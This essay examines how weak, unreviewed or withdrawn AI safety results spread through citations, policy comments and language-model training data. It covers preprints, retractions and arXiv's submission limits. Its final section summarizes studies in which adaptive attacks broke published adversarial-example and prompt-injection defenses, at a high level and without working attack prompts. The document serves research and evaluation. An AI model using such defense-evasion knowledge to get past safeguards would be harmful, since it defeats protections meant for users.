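# How weak or unreviewed AI safety results spread through citation and training data

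## What counts as a weak result, and the two routes by which it spreads

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers never intended. Researchers post manuscripts online and companies publish tests of their own products, and people begin to rely on much of this work before any independent expert has examined it. Many of these results are sound, but some rest on weak evidence. A weak result can keep spreading after someone has shown it to be wrong, because later authors repeat it and because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that contains it.

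In a hypothetical case, researchers post a paper on an AI defense, a method meant to stop people from misleading or misusing an AI system, and report that it blocks 98% of attacks. Other authors cite the figure, and an AI company collects the paper, along with millions of other documents, to train its next model. A year later, a second team designs attacks to get around the defense and succeeds most of the time.

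The inventors ran a fixed test, in which they chose a set of attacks in advance and counted how many the defense stopped. The second team ran an adaptive test, in which the tester knows the defense and adjusts to it. Both counts can be accurate, and nobody need have lied. The mistake is the broader claim that the defense blocks attacks in general, which most readers will have taken from the 98% figure.

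### Unreviewed, weak and false

A result can be unreviewed, weak or false without being the other two, though people often treat these words as if they meant the same thing. A result is unreviewed if no independent expert had to approve it before it appeared. It is weak if the evidence behind it would not persuade a careful reader who saw all of it. It is false if what it claims is untrue, regardless of the evidence or who reviewed it.

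Unreviewed work can be right. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* describes a manuscript, posted in 2023, that reported a room-temperature superconductor. Within a couple of weeks, other researchers had posted manuscripts that seemed to debunk the claim. No journal had vetted the claim or the rebuttals, so a reader who ignored all unreviewed work would have missed the correction too.

A weak result may turn out to be partly true. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded incidents, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that use AI. The eight groups in their table account for all 2,272. The percentage therefore measures the share of incidents attributed to those eight groups, and it would be the same if AI had played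 no part in most of their attacks. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups and said it was untrue that they even use AI. Siegel later said the paper's main point was that the use of AI in ransomware is increasing. That much smaller claim could be correct even though the 80% figure has no good support.

Accurate measurements can also fail to support the conclusion drawn from them. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* gives the example of a widely reported manuscript suggesting that ChatGPT had become worse over time. Other researchers pointed out that ChatGPT's performance on coding tasks improved once some new code surrounding its answers was removed. Much of the drop in scores may therefore have come from the format of the answers.

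The opposite problem is weak evidence that looks strong. Toner-Rodgers (2024), then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that a large company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in a randomized order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials. Randomization is one of the best ways to separate cause from coincidence, so the design would have been good if the data were real. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. It cited student privacy law and did not disclose what its review had found. The announcement is a reason to stop using the 44% figure, but it is not evidence that AI tools fail to help materials scientists.

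Nor does review guarantee truth. Researchers have broken AI defenses that had passed conference review and had stopped nearly every attack their inventors tried.

### Kinds of document and who checks them

In most sciences, researchers publish mainly in journals, where an editor decides whether to print each manuscript on the advice of outside experts. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that computer science relies more on conferences, where a program committee reviews the papers. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) describes how one of the largest machine learning conferences does this. Authors submit anonymously and fill in a checklist covering topics such as reproducibility and ethics. The organizers' software hides a paper from any reviewer who has recently shared an employer with one of its authors, and people who have written research papers together in the last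 three years must declare a conflict. An area chair oversees and weighs the reviews for a group of papers, and the chairs' judgment largely determines which papers are accepted, according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026).

This is a serious check, but it mostly covers the written paper. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit their code but does not require all of them to, so a reviewer may have nothing to run. The conflict rules cover only relations between authors and reviewers, and do not stop a company from submitting a study of its own product.

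Workshop papers are easy to confuse with conference papers because workshops take place alongside the main conference and carry its name. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) describes workshops as informal venues for work in progress. Each workshop's organizers recruit their own reviewers and should aim for three reviews per paper. Accepted papers do not appear in the conference proceedings. A reference that gives only "NeurIPS" and a year may be to a workshop paper or a conference paper.

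A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, or without it. Zhou and colleagues note that preprint servers conduct only basic screening, such as checks for plagiarism or offensive content, and typically post a submission within a few days. On arXiv, the server that most AI researchers use, volunteer experts called moderators check whether a paper is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, if the paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it.

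arXiv made one exception in October 2025, when it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles, which survey other people's work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Papers reporting new experiments do not need prior review. A survey of AI defenses on arXiv may therefore have passed peer review even if the experiments it summarizes have not.

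A vendor paper is a report or paper that a company wrote or co-wrote about something it sells or a problem it sells a remedy for. It can appear anywhere, and how it is checked depends on where it appears. Two of the ransomware paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, and the paper appeared in an MIT working paper series. Institutions circulate working papers as drafts, generally without outside referees, but the cover carried MIT's name. A commercial interest makes it more important that somebody without that interest has repeated the test, though it does not make the result wrong.

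AI companies also publish model reports, often called "system cards", when they release a new model. These describe what the model can do and how it performed on safety tests. Company staff choose most of the tests, run them and approve the text. Some companies invite outside testers, but no independent editor can refuse publication. These reports are the only source for many facts about a model, because only the company has full access to it.

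Much AI safety discussion takes place in posts on forums such as LessWrong. No referee reads a post before it appears, and any checking happens in the comments. Posts can still be candid about their limits. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, a post about the MIT preprint, begins with a disclosure that its author is a physicist who works on computational materials science and does not know much about research firms or economics.

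Predatory venues are journals or conferences that charge fees and claim to peer-review papers but do little or no review. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* points out that they present their papers as rigorously reviewed. In this respect they are worse than preprint servers, because a preprint has usually had no more scrutiny than a paper in a predatory venue, but its readers can know that.

### Retraction, withdrawal and disappearance

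A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from an American standards body, treats the notice as a separate publication from the paper it concerns. Journals keep the text of the paper available except in rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy.

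A retracted finding may still be true. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, recommends retraction when there is clear evidence that findings are unreliable, whether from fraud or honest error. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists other grounds, including plagiarism, unethical research and failure to disclose a major conflict of interest. A plagiarized result, for example, may be true. If concerns are credible but the evidence is inconclusive, an editor can publish an expression of concern to warn readers while an investigation continues. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes the committee's chair complaining that some retraction notices give no reason.

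Preprints have no journal editor to retract them, so their authors or hosts withdraw them instead. What remains after a withdrawal varies a good deal among arXiv (*Withdrawing an article*), SSRN, a server popular in the social sciences (*SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*), and the research platform OSF (*Withdrawing a Preprint*).

| What happens | Who acts | What a reader can still find |
|---|---|---|
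| Journal retraction | The journal | The paper and a separate notice |
| arXiv withdrawal | The author, or arXiv itself | A new version with the reason but no text; all earlier versions in full |
| SSRN withdrawal after a journal retraction | SSRN | A notice and a link to the journal's notice; no abstract or PDF |
| OSF withdrawal | The author, with a moderator's approval on moderated services | Title, authors and a reason, if the author gives one |
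| Report taken off a website | The site's owner | Whatever the owner decides to leave |

MIT understood arXiv's rules to mean that only an author could request the withdrawal of the MIT preprint. It directed the author to do so, and when no request came, MIT asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, which arXiv has since done. The forum post's title calls the paper "retracted", but no journal had published it, so no journal could retract it or issue the notice that a retraction database would normally pick up.

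The response to the ransomware paper was the least formal. After experts criticized the paper, MIT's Sloan business school removed it from its site and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews," TechRadar reports. The note did not mention the 80% figure or whether readers should stop using it. Surviving copies of the original contain no warning.

### How results spread through people and through models

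The older route is through people. A researcher cites a paper in an introduction, a journalist reports it, a consultant puts the number on a slide, and the next writer may cite any of these instead of the original. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a cybersecurity news site that AI had powered 80.83% of the incidents and that the statistic "isn't theoretical." The paper's own summary had made the claim almost as strongly, so Sivesind didn't have to be unusually careless to repeat it. A result can also spread this way without being published in a journal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, said in MIT's announcement that the preprint was already affecting discussions and projections about AI and science.

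The newer route runs through language models, and a result can enter a model's answers in two ways. One is training. Developers assemble a collection of text called a training corpus, and the model practices predicting that text, piece by piece, while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers called parameters. Afterwards the model can restate many claims from the corpus, but the parameters do not store a list of which document each claim came from. The corpus ends at a date called the training cutoff. If a journal retracts a paper after that date, a model trained on the paper will not have learned of the retraction.

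Scientific papers can reach a corpus directly or through copies. arXiv's *Policy for full-content harvesting* forbids outsiders from collecting the whole site without special arrangement but supports bulk downloads for certain purposes. News articles, blog posts and discussions of the same papers appear across the open web.

The other way is retrieval, in which a program looks up documents when someone asks a question and gives them to the model before it answers. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Retrieval can find documents published after the training cutoff, such as a retraction from last week. TechRadar notes that Google's AI search assistant described the ransomware figure as "not supported by current data."

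But retrieval helps only if the search returns the correction, or a copy of the paper that carries it. arXiv displays a warning banner on the page for an early version of a withdrawn paper, but a PDF saved before the withdrawal has no banner, and at least one plain-text copy of the record for Toner-Rodgers's first version gives the 44% figure with no warning. Preprints are especially likely to leave such copies behind. The biology preprint server bioRxiv explains in *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) that it almost never removes papers, partly because search engines and other services index them. Journals have a related problem. NISO wants both software and human readers to be able to recognize a retracted paper, but it reports that some publishers make this harder. Some give the retraction notice the same DOI as the paper, although databases use this permanent identifier to tell documents apart,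 and some delete the paper's record when they should update it.

The two routes reinforce each other. Every article that repeats a claim adds a document that a developer may collect for training, so a much-cited result can enter a corpus many times in different words, while a correction that few people discuss enters it once or twice. People then use models to find literature, summarize it and draft new text, and they can copy a claim from a model's output into a new paper with a new citation. The Decoder reports that arXiv attributes its recent surge in submissions partly to generative AI, and that many of the review articles it received were little more than annotated bibliographies. Such a paper repeats its sources' claims without testing them, and it can then become training text.

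Suppose the invented defense paper appears in January, the model's training cutoff falls in June, and the adaptive test comes out the following January. That spring, a user who asks the model about the defense with retrieval switched off may well be told that it blocks 98% of attacks. If the user repeats the figure in a paper, the next training corpus will contain it again, with a date later than the test that refuted it.

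## Where AI safety results are published and who relies on them

Researchers publish AI safety work at conferences, on arXiv, on company websites and on forums, which makes the field hard to survey. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the output of AI companies and universities using OpenAlex, a large open database of papers and citations. OpenAlex held no papers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so they collected those from Anthropic's website. It is hard to measure what share of AI safety results an independent expert has checked for the same reason. Surveys tend to cover only parts of the field, some with very small samples.

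### Independent checks in the literature

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers against five criteria. Alignment is the problem of keeping the goals and behavior of highly capable AI systems compatible with human values. Four papers dealt with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. Three dealt with safety evaluation, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. Two studied the internal workings of models, and one studied robustness, or how well a system copes with attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

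| What Navaie looked for | Papers that had it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results for the worst case or under attack | 4 of 10 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0% to 27.8% |
| Substantive discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8% to 40.4% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The intervals are wide because the sample is small. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would still include no paper that did about 6% of the time. The result is good evidence that citing such checks is not standard practice, but it is compatible with one paper in ten doing so.

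In this pilot, Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so there is no measure of how much a second coder would have agreed. The intervals also do not account for coding errors. Navaie calls the figures indicative and is preparing a study of at least 30 papers with two coders.

The verification criterion is also hard for a new paper to meet. It usually has no replication to cite, because other teams can seldom replicate a result before it is published. Authors could commission a hostile test before publication, as Navaie recommends for major safety claims. But a paper whose findings other teams confirmed a year later would presumably still score zero. The pilot therefore suggests that alignment papers rarely have outside verification when they are published, but it gives little evidence of how many receive it later.

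Only the three papers on safety evaluation and the one on robustness, where attacks are part of the subject, reported worst-case or adversarial results. None of the six papers on training methods or the internal workings of models did, though a claim that a training method makes a model safer also needs adversarial testing. Alignment papers did best on stating their limitations, but Navaie points out that the standard was low, since any substantive limitations section was enough.

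Formal peer review may be almost entirely absent from one branch of AI safety, the work on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Engineers have used safety cases for decades in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and AI companies and government researchers have recently begun to adapt them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) list 13 documents on safety cases for advanced AI, from sources including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They write that none has undergone formal peer review, probably because people in the field work to such short deadlines. They present the list as illustrative rather than complete. Two of the documents are company safety policies, which journals would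 not be expected to review, but the other 11 are papers and reports.

Other organizations soon relied on this work. Feakins and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, both major international documents, use two of the unreviewed papers to define safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to the same work in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK institute have based templates on one of the papers.

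At least one recommendation that an expert referee might have questioned also spread this way. A 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers examine "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and the International AI Safety Report cited the suggestion. According to Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers had originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, and authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them. Readers of the international report would have had little reason to suspect this history. Feakins and colleagues are not neutral, since they come from the older field of safety engineering and want AI researchers to adopt more of its methods. Risk cases may still prove useful for AI.

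### The citation advantage of company research

To measure whose work other researchers cite, Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to help classify the papers and counted 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

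Many of these papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half its citations. By this count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. They led mainly because their papers had more citations on average. When Strauss and colleagues counted papers alone, only Google DeepMind was ahead of every university.

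Across generative AI as a whole, company papers received an average of 78 citations and university papers 22. A few famous papers can raise an average, but the study also estimated that company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being in the most-cited 1%, after adjusting for topic, including whether the paper was about safety.

These figures probably understate the companies' lead. The data seems to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's citation total for generative AI from 17,709 by nearly three quarters. The study also left out system cards.

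Citations measure attention, which company papers can attract for innocent reasons. Companies have more computing power and study models that millions of people use. As Strauss and colleagues acknowledge, companies also often refine ideas that began in universities, and citation counts don't measure originality. Still, many of the safety results that other researchers repeat most often come from businesses with a commercial interest in the findings.

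Outsiders can check only some of these results. They can attack a public model or try to break a published defense, but they usually cannot see usage records, safety incident reports or internal test results. Strauss and colleagues argue that this makes independent verification nearly impossible. Their conclusion seems too strong for claims about how a public model responds to attacks, but about right for claims about what happens among a company's users. Few papers covered harms among users. A keyword search found that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

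### Preprints in advice to regulators

Before an American federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. Agencies also ask for information this way before they have a proposal. The public file for each proposal or request is called a docket. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 dockets related to AI. They excluded comments shorter than two pages, near-identical comments from organized campaigns and unusable files, which left 2,664 comments.

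Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the references from these comments, then checked whether each cited research article had been peer reviewed by the date of the comment. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints. They compare this with an earlier finding by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne that preprints' share of citations in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

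Commenters cited 921 distinct preprints, each about twice on average. Peer-reviewed venues later published 401 of them, or 43.5%. Some of the other 520 were recent, and some authors may never have submitted their work to a journal or conference, so these preprints did not necessarily fail review. Tran and colleagues mention an estimate that up to 66% of computer science preprints eventually reach a peer-reviewed venue, and they suspect the cited preprints fall short of that mostly because they have had less time to be published.

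All types of commenter cited preprints. Preprints' share of research citations ranged from 26.4% among trade associations and coalitions to 51.0% among civil society organizations. These differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for comment length and for organizations that commented repeatedly.

The types differed much more in how much evidence they supplied. In these comments, businesses cited less than every other group except individuals, despite a common worry that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material that only they can produce. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society organizations and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Businesses mostly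 cited websites, a category that includes news stories, company blogs and technical reports.

This doesn't show that industry as a whole gives regulators little evidence. Trade associations often represent the same companies, and they cited legal and government sources at two to three times the rate businesses did. Companies can also make their case through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, none of which appears in a docket.

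In the self-citation analysis, 55.8% of the 779 commenters cited work from their own organization at least once, but 38 commenters accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, as an earlier study of the food industry had found, but they saw no reliable difference between types of organization.

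When businesses cited their own research, they stood out for citing preprints, which made up 75 of their 117 self-citations (64.1%), compared with 178 of 462 (38.5%) for universities. Tran and colleagues present this as a lead for further study because they had not set out to test it, and the business figure rests on a small number of citations. If the pattern holds up, companies are giving regulators some of their own research as ordinary scholarly references, even though nobody outside the company has formally reviewed it.

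The comments concern AI regulation in general, including copyright, so the 41.9% figure does not measure AI safety research. The study did not examine why a commenter cited a paper, or whether any official read or relied on it. A commenter might cite a preprint to criticize it. The study also divided articles only into preprints and peer-reviewed work, with no separate category for predatory journals. Articles in those journals would presumably count as peer-reviewed, and the figures do not show how many there were.

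### The growing supply of preprints

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's announcement of new limits. In September 2026 it received 40,363. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. These totals cover every subject on arXiv, including physics and mathematics, but submissions to its artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those last two years, Avasthi (2026) notes in a blog post about the limits.

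Not all of this growth is bad, because AI tools can speed up real research as well as the production of worthless papers. But arXiv reports more "thin papers of narrow scope", more authors splitting one study into several papers, and more dense text written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told 404 Media that a fairly small proportion of authors submit a large number of low-quality papers (Gault, 2026). Volunteer moderators have to read them all, so careful authors can wait days or weeks. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

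arXiv has tightened its rules in several steps, beginning with the October 2025 rule on computer science surveys and position papers. Strictly speaking, these had never been on its list of accepted types of paper, and moderators had let them in at their own discretion, The Decoder reports. In January 2026 it stopped accepting an academic email address as a sufficient qualification for new authors, who now need an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

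Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at any time. Rejected papers count toward the total. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns submitting. arXiv describes the limit as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, the first month under the cap, to a record 42,152. But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. One month is too short to show whether the cap has slowed growth, and the cap was never likely to affect the many authors who submit one or two papers.

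arXiv's moderators rejected a growing share of papers after 2023, when tools such as ChatGPT came into wide use, according to a graph that arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, shared with the research institute Data & Society. But moderators do not test a paper's results. AI safety researchers could, but unless their number grows as quickly as the number of preprints, the average preprint will get less of their attention.

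### Fast publication and formal review

Many AI researchers have good reasons to publish before review. A company may replace a model within months, and a warning about the model is most useful while people still use it. Preprints are free to read, while some journals charge for access. Preprints can also draw criticism quickly, as happened with the supposed room-temperature superconductor.

Avasthi applies this argument to submission limits. A researcher with AI tools and automated equipment can now get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi argues that under arXiv's cap, the amount of science entering the record each month depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. This is a fair objection to a fixed quota, which treats productive researchers and spammers alike. It is a less persuasive objection to screening, because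 large numbers of poor papers also delay the good ones, and someone has to tell them apart.

In *An Alignment Journal*, a post on the policies of a planned journal for alignment research, the organizers argue for formal review largely because expert review is often missing for all but the most popular work. They grant that online posting is extremely fast and that a few papers receive deep scrutiny, but they describe feedback on preprints, technical reports and forum posts as very uneven. They say that reviewers get little professional reward for informal comments and that workshops are poor filters. They also say that people who communicate AI risks to the public prefer peer-reviewed research.

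Their announcement, also titled *An Alignment Journal*, proposes to address some of these problems by paying reviewers and crediting them for their work. Reviewers would also write an abstract combining their assessments of the paper. Readers of an ordinary journal learn only that a paper passed review. In this abstract, reviewers could warn that an experiment was sound but its conclusion too broad, and people who read only the abstract would easily find the warning. The organizers also plan to automate some tasks and promise rapid decisions.

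An AI alignment journal needs reviewers who know the field well, and many such people work for the companies whose research they would review. Funding can also create conflicts of interest. In the comments on the LessWrong announcement of *An Alignment Journal*, one of its organizers argued that funding from an AI company wasn't worth the risk of actual or apparent bias. If the journal accepted such funding, it would at least have to attach a disclosure to every paper by one of the company's employees and keep the editor and reviewers independent of the company. The organizer was more open to personal donations from current or former employees, and said that the journal had enough money for its first year.

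The disagreement depends partly on how much checking happens once a paper is online. A famous preprint may have hundreds of expert readers, some of whom will try to break its method, so two or three referees would add little. A preprint that few experts read may get no criticism, yet a lobbyist can still cite it and a developer can still train a language model on it. Formal review probably helps these papers most. But referees who only read the manuscript could miss that a defense would fail an adaptive test.

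Authors can get both speed and review by posting a preprint and submitting it to a journal on the same day, but other people may use the preprint before the review is finished. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, even the 401 preprints that later passed peer review had not yet done so when they reached regulators.

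## What happens when published AI defenses are tested again

AI defenses are easier to check than most AI safety results. If a defense's code is public, another team can run the defense and try to break it. Researchers have done this for about ten years, mostly with defenses that had passed peer review, and most of the defenses they tested failed.

### Why a fixed test can flatter a defense

A fixed test can expose a weak defense, but its attacks are usually older than the defense and were designed to beat earlier systems. If they fail, the defense may be strong or the attacks may only need adjusting, and the test can't show which. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, call such tests "of very limited utility".

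A fixed test also measures a defense's average performance against the chosen attacks, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Someone searching for it may find it much sooner and can then use it repeatedly.

An adaptive test is closer to the attacks a defense will face in use. Security engineers generally assume that attackers know how a defense works, since it is hard to keep a design secret for long. The tester still has to stay within the limits the inventors set. If they claimed only that a classifier could withstand small changes to an image, fooling it with large changes does not refute their claim.

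Fixed tests take little effort to run and repeat, and they show whether a defense stops people who copy known attacks. Adaptive tests take time and depend on the tester's skill, so a defense may survive one only because the tester was unskilled. A tester's success rate is best read as a minimum, because a better attacker might succeed more often.

Even a good adaptive test can miss some errors. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines guardrails, programs that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. The guardrail had a statistically significant benefit in either three of four conditions or none, depending only on which text it was given to read during scoring. The attack, prompts, defense and judging method were the same in both cases, and a stronger attack would not have exposed the problem.

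### Re-tests of image classifiers

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Small changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have proposed many defenses against this.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defenses accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They kept to the limits each paper had set. Six of the defenses failed completely and one failed partly. With four of these seven, each tested on its own, the classifier labeled no images correctly under attack. With the better of the two defenses that held up, the classifier still labeled 47% of images correctly, consistent with the claims of the defense's inventors.

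Researchers then began to test their own defenses more seriously. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses that had faced an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the newer defenses were any stronger, they chose thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Accuracy under attack fell well below the published figure for all thirteen, and most gave no more protection than a baseline model. The teams behind twelve of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team did not reply.

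Almost all the people who built these defenses had run adaptive tests of their own, so the words "adaptive test" in a paper are weak evidence that a defense works. Tramèr and colleagues found that many had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Better tests required no new technical tools. People who have spent months building a defense also find it hard to put as much effort into breaking it. Tramèr and colleagues allow that some versions of the underlying ideas might improve a classifier's resistance, and they do not conclude that the ideas are worthless.

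All 22 defenses in these two studies came from peer-reviewed papers, and only two held up. Acceptance at a good conference was therefore weak evidence that a defense worked. Neither study tested a comparable group of rejected papers, which may have been worse, so the results don't show that review is useless. A post on Carlini's website, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, criticizes conferences for rejecting good papers about defenses against more limited threats because the results are not amazing enough. If that is right, reviewers favor the broad claims that are least likely to survive a re-test.

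Reviewers have also missed errors that were visible in the paper. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) re-tested Sabre, a defense accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The inventors' evaluation code contained a bug, and when Carlini changed one line of the code, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

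In a blog post about the case, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) argues that the paper's own figures should have alerted the reviewers. The paper reported over 60% accuracy at identifying handwritten digits when an attacker could change an image enough to erase the digit. A classifier would then have to guess among ten digits, so it could not reliably exceed 10%. Elsewhere, the paper reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). The inventors replied that the defense removes noise from images, but Carlini did not accept this explanation. The same conference had accepted a defense with similarly impossible figures the year before.

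### Re-tests of language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve recent defenses for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both fixed and adaptive tests on seven defenses. The defenses are meant to protect AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email, from prompt injection, or hostile instructions in material the agent reads. For each defense, the researchers recorded the success rate of the most successful attack in each kind of test. On Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download and run, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% in the fixed tests to 41.8%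 in the adaptive ones. The increase on Llama-3.1-8B was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

Some of the defenses that did best in the fixed tests did badly in the adaptive ones, with attack success rates of up to 50%, so the fixed results could have led someone to choose a weak defense.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The fixed tests used 420 cases, but He and colleagues ran the adaptive tests on only 40, which they call a "vulnerable subset", because testing all 420 would have taken too many resources. If these 40 cases were already easier to attack, part of the rise from 21.7% to 41.8% comes from the choice of cases. A fixed test on the same 40 would give a cleaner comparison. The sample is also small. If attacks succeed in 20 of 40 cases, sampling error alone would allow a true success rate between about 35% and 65%.

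He and colleagues also had a reason to want the older defenses to do badly, since their paper proposes a new one. In their own adaptive tests, attacks on the new defense succeeded 2.92% of the time on average on one model and 3.75% on the other. This is better evidence than a fixed test would give. But nearly all of the thirteen defenses that failed in 2020 had also survived their inventors' adaptive tests, so these figures are provisional until another team has tried to break the defense.

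Some newer defenses have had hardly any independent testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model, often by applying fixed rules to what the agent may do. The inventors of two such systems have found ways to attack them, and another team has re-tested both on harder tasks. Nobody has yet tested the whole class systematically with a range of adaptive attacks. Fixed rules should be harder to get around than a classifier's judgment, so these systems may well do better than earlier defenses, but there is too little evidence so far to say.

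### Who chooses the defenses

Re-testers chose which defenses to examine rather than drawing them at random from the literature, so we can't conclude from their combined results that around nine in ten published defenses fail.

The 2018 study is least affected by this problem because it covered almost every relevant paper at one conference. Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed to work only against attackers who cannot see inside the model. The seven failures they found among the other nine defenses are therefore a fair description of that group at ICLR that year. They are weaker evidence about other years, and no direct evidence about papers that ICLR rejected or never received.

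Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas. If they expected two to fail in the same circumstances, they included only one, so they evidently had some idea of the weaknesses beforehand. They reported every defense they initially selected, so they did not drop any that survived. Because the sample was not random, its thirteen failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate among similar papers. In a random sample, thirteen failures out of thirteen would imply a rate of at least about 75%, with 95% confidence.

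Other re-tests have no clear denominator. Carlini reports breaking more than 30 published defenses, but that number excludes papers that looked too strong, too obscure or too uninteresting to attack. Re-testers who fail to break a defense also have less to publish. Both tendencies would make the published failure rate higher than the true one. However, a defense that nobody has broken may not have been tested by a capable attacker.

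Much of the work also depends on a few people. Carlini took part in the 2018, 2020, 2024 and 2025 re-tests. One small group's interests have therefore shaped which defenses received attention. This doesn't make the results less reliable, particularly as the teams released code in 2018 and 2020 for others to check. In a blog post about Sabre, Carlini estimates that hundreds or thousands of people could do such work, and offers dinner to anyone who breaks the next such defense from a top security conference before he does.

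For these reasons, the rates give at best a rough starting estimate of the probability that a new defense will fail. They support with some confidence the more limited conclusion that a good result on a fixed test, even in a peer-reviewed paper, is weak evidence that a defense will stop a determined attacker.

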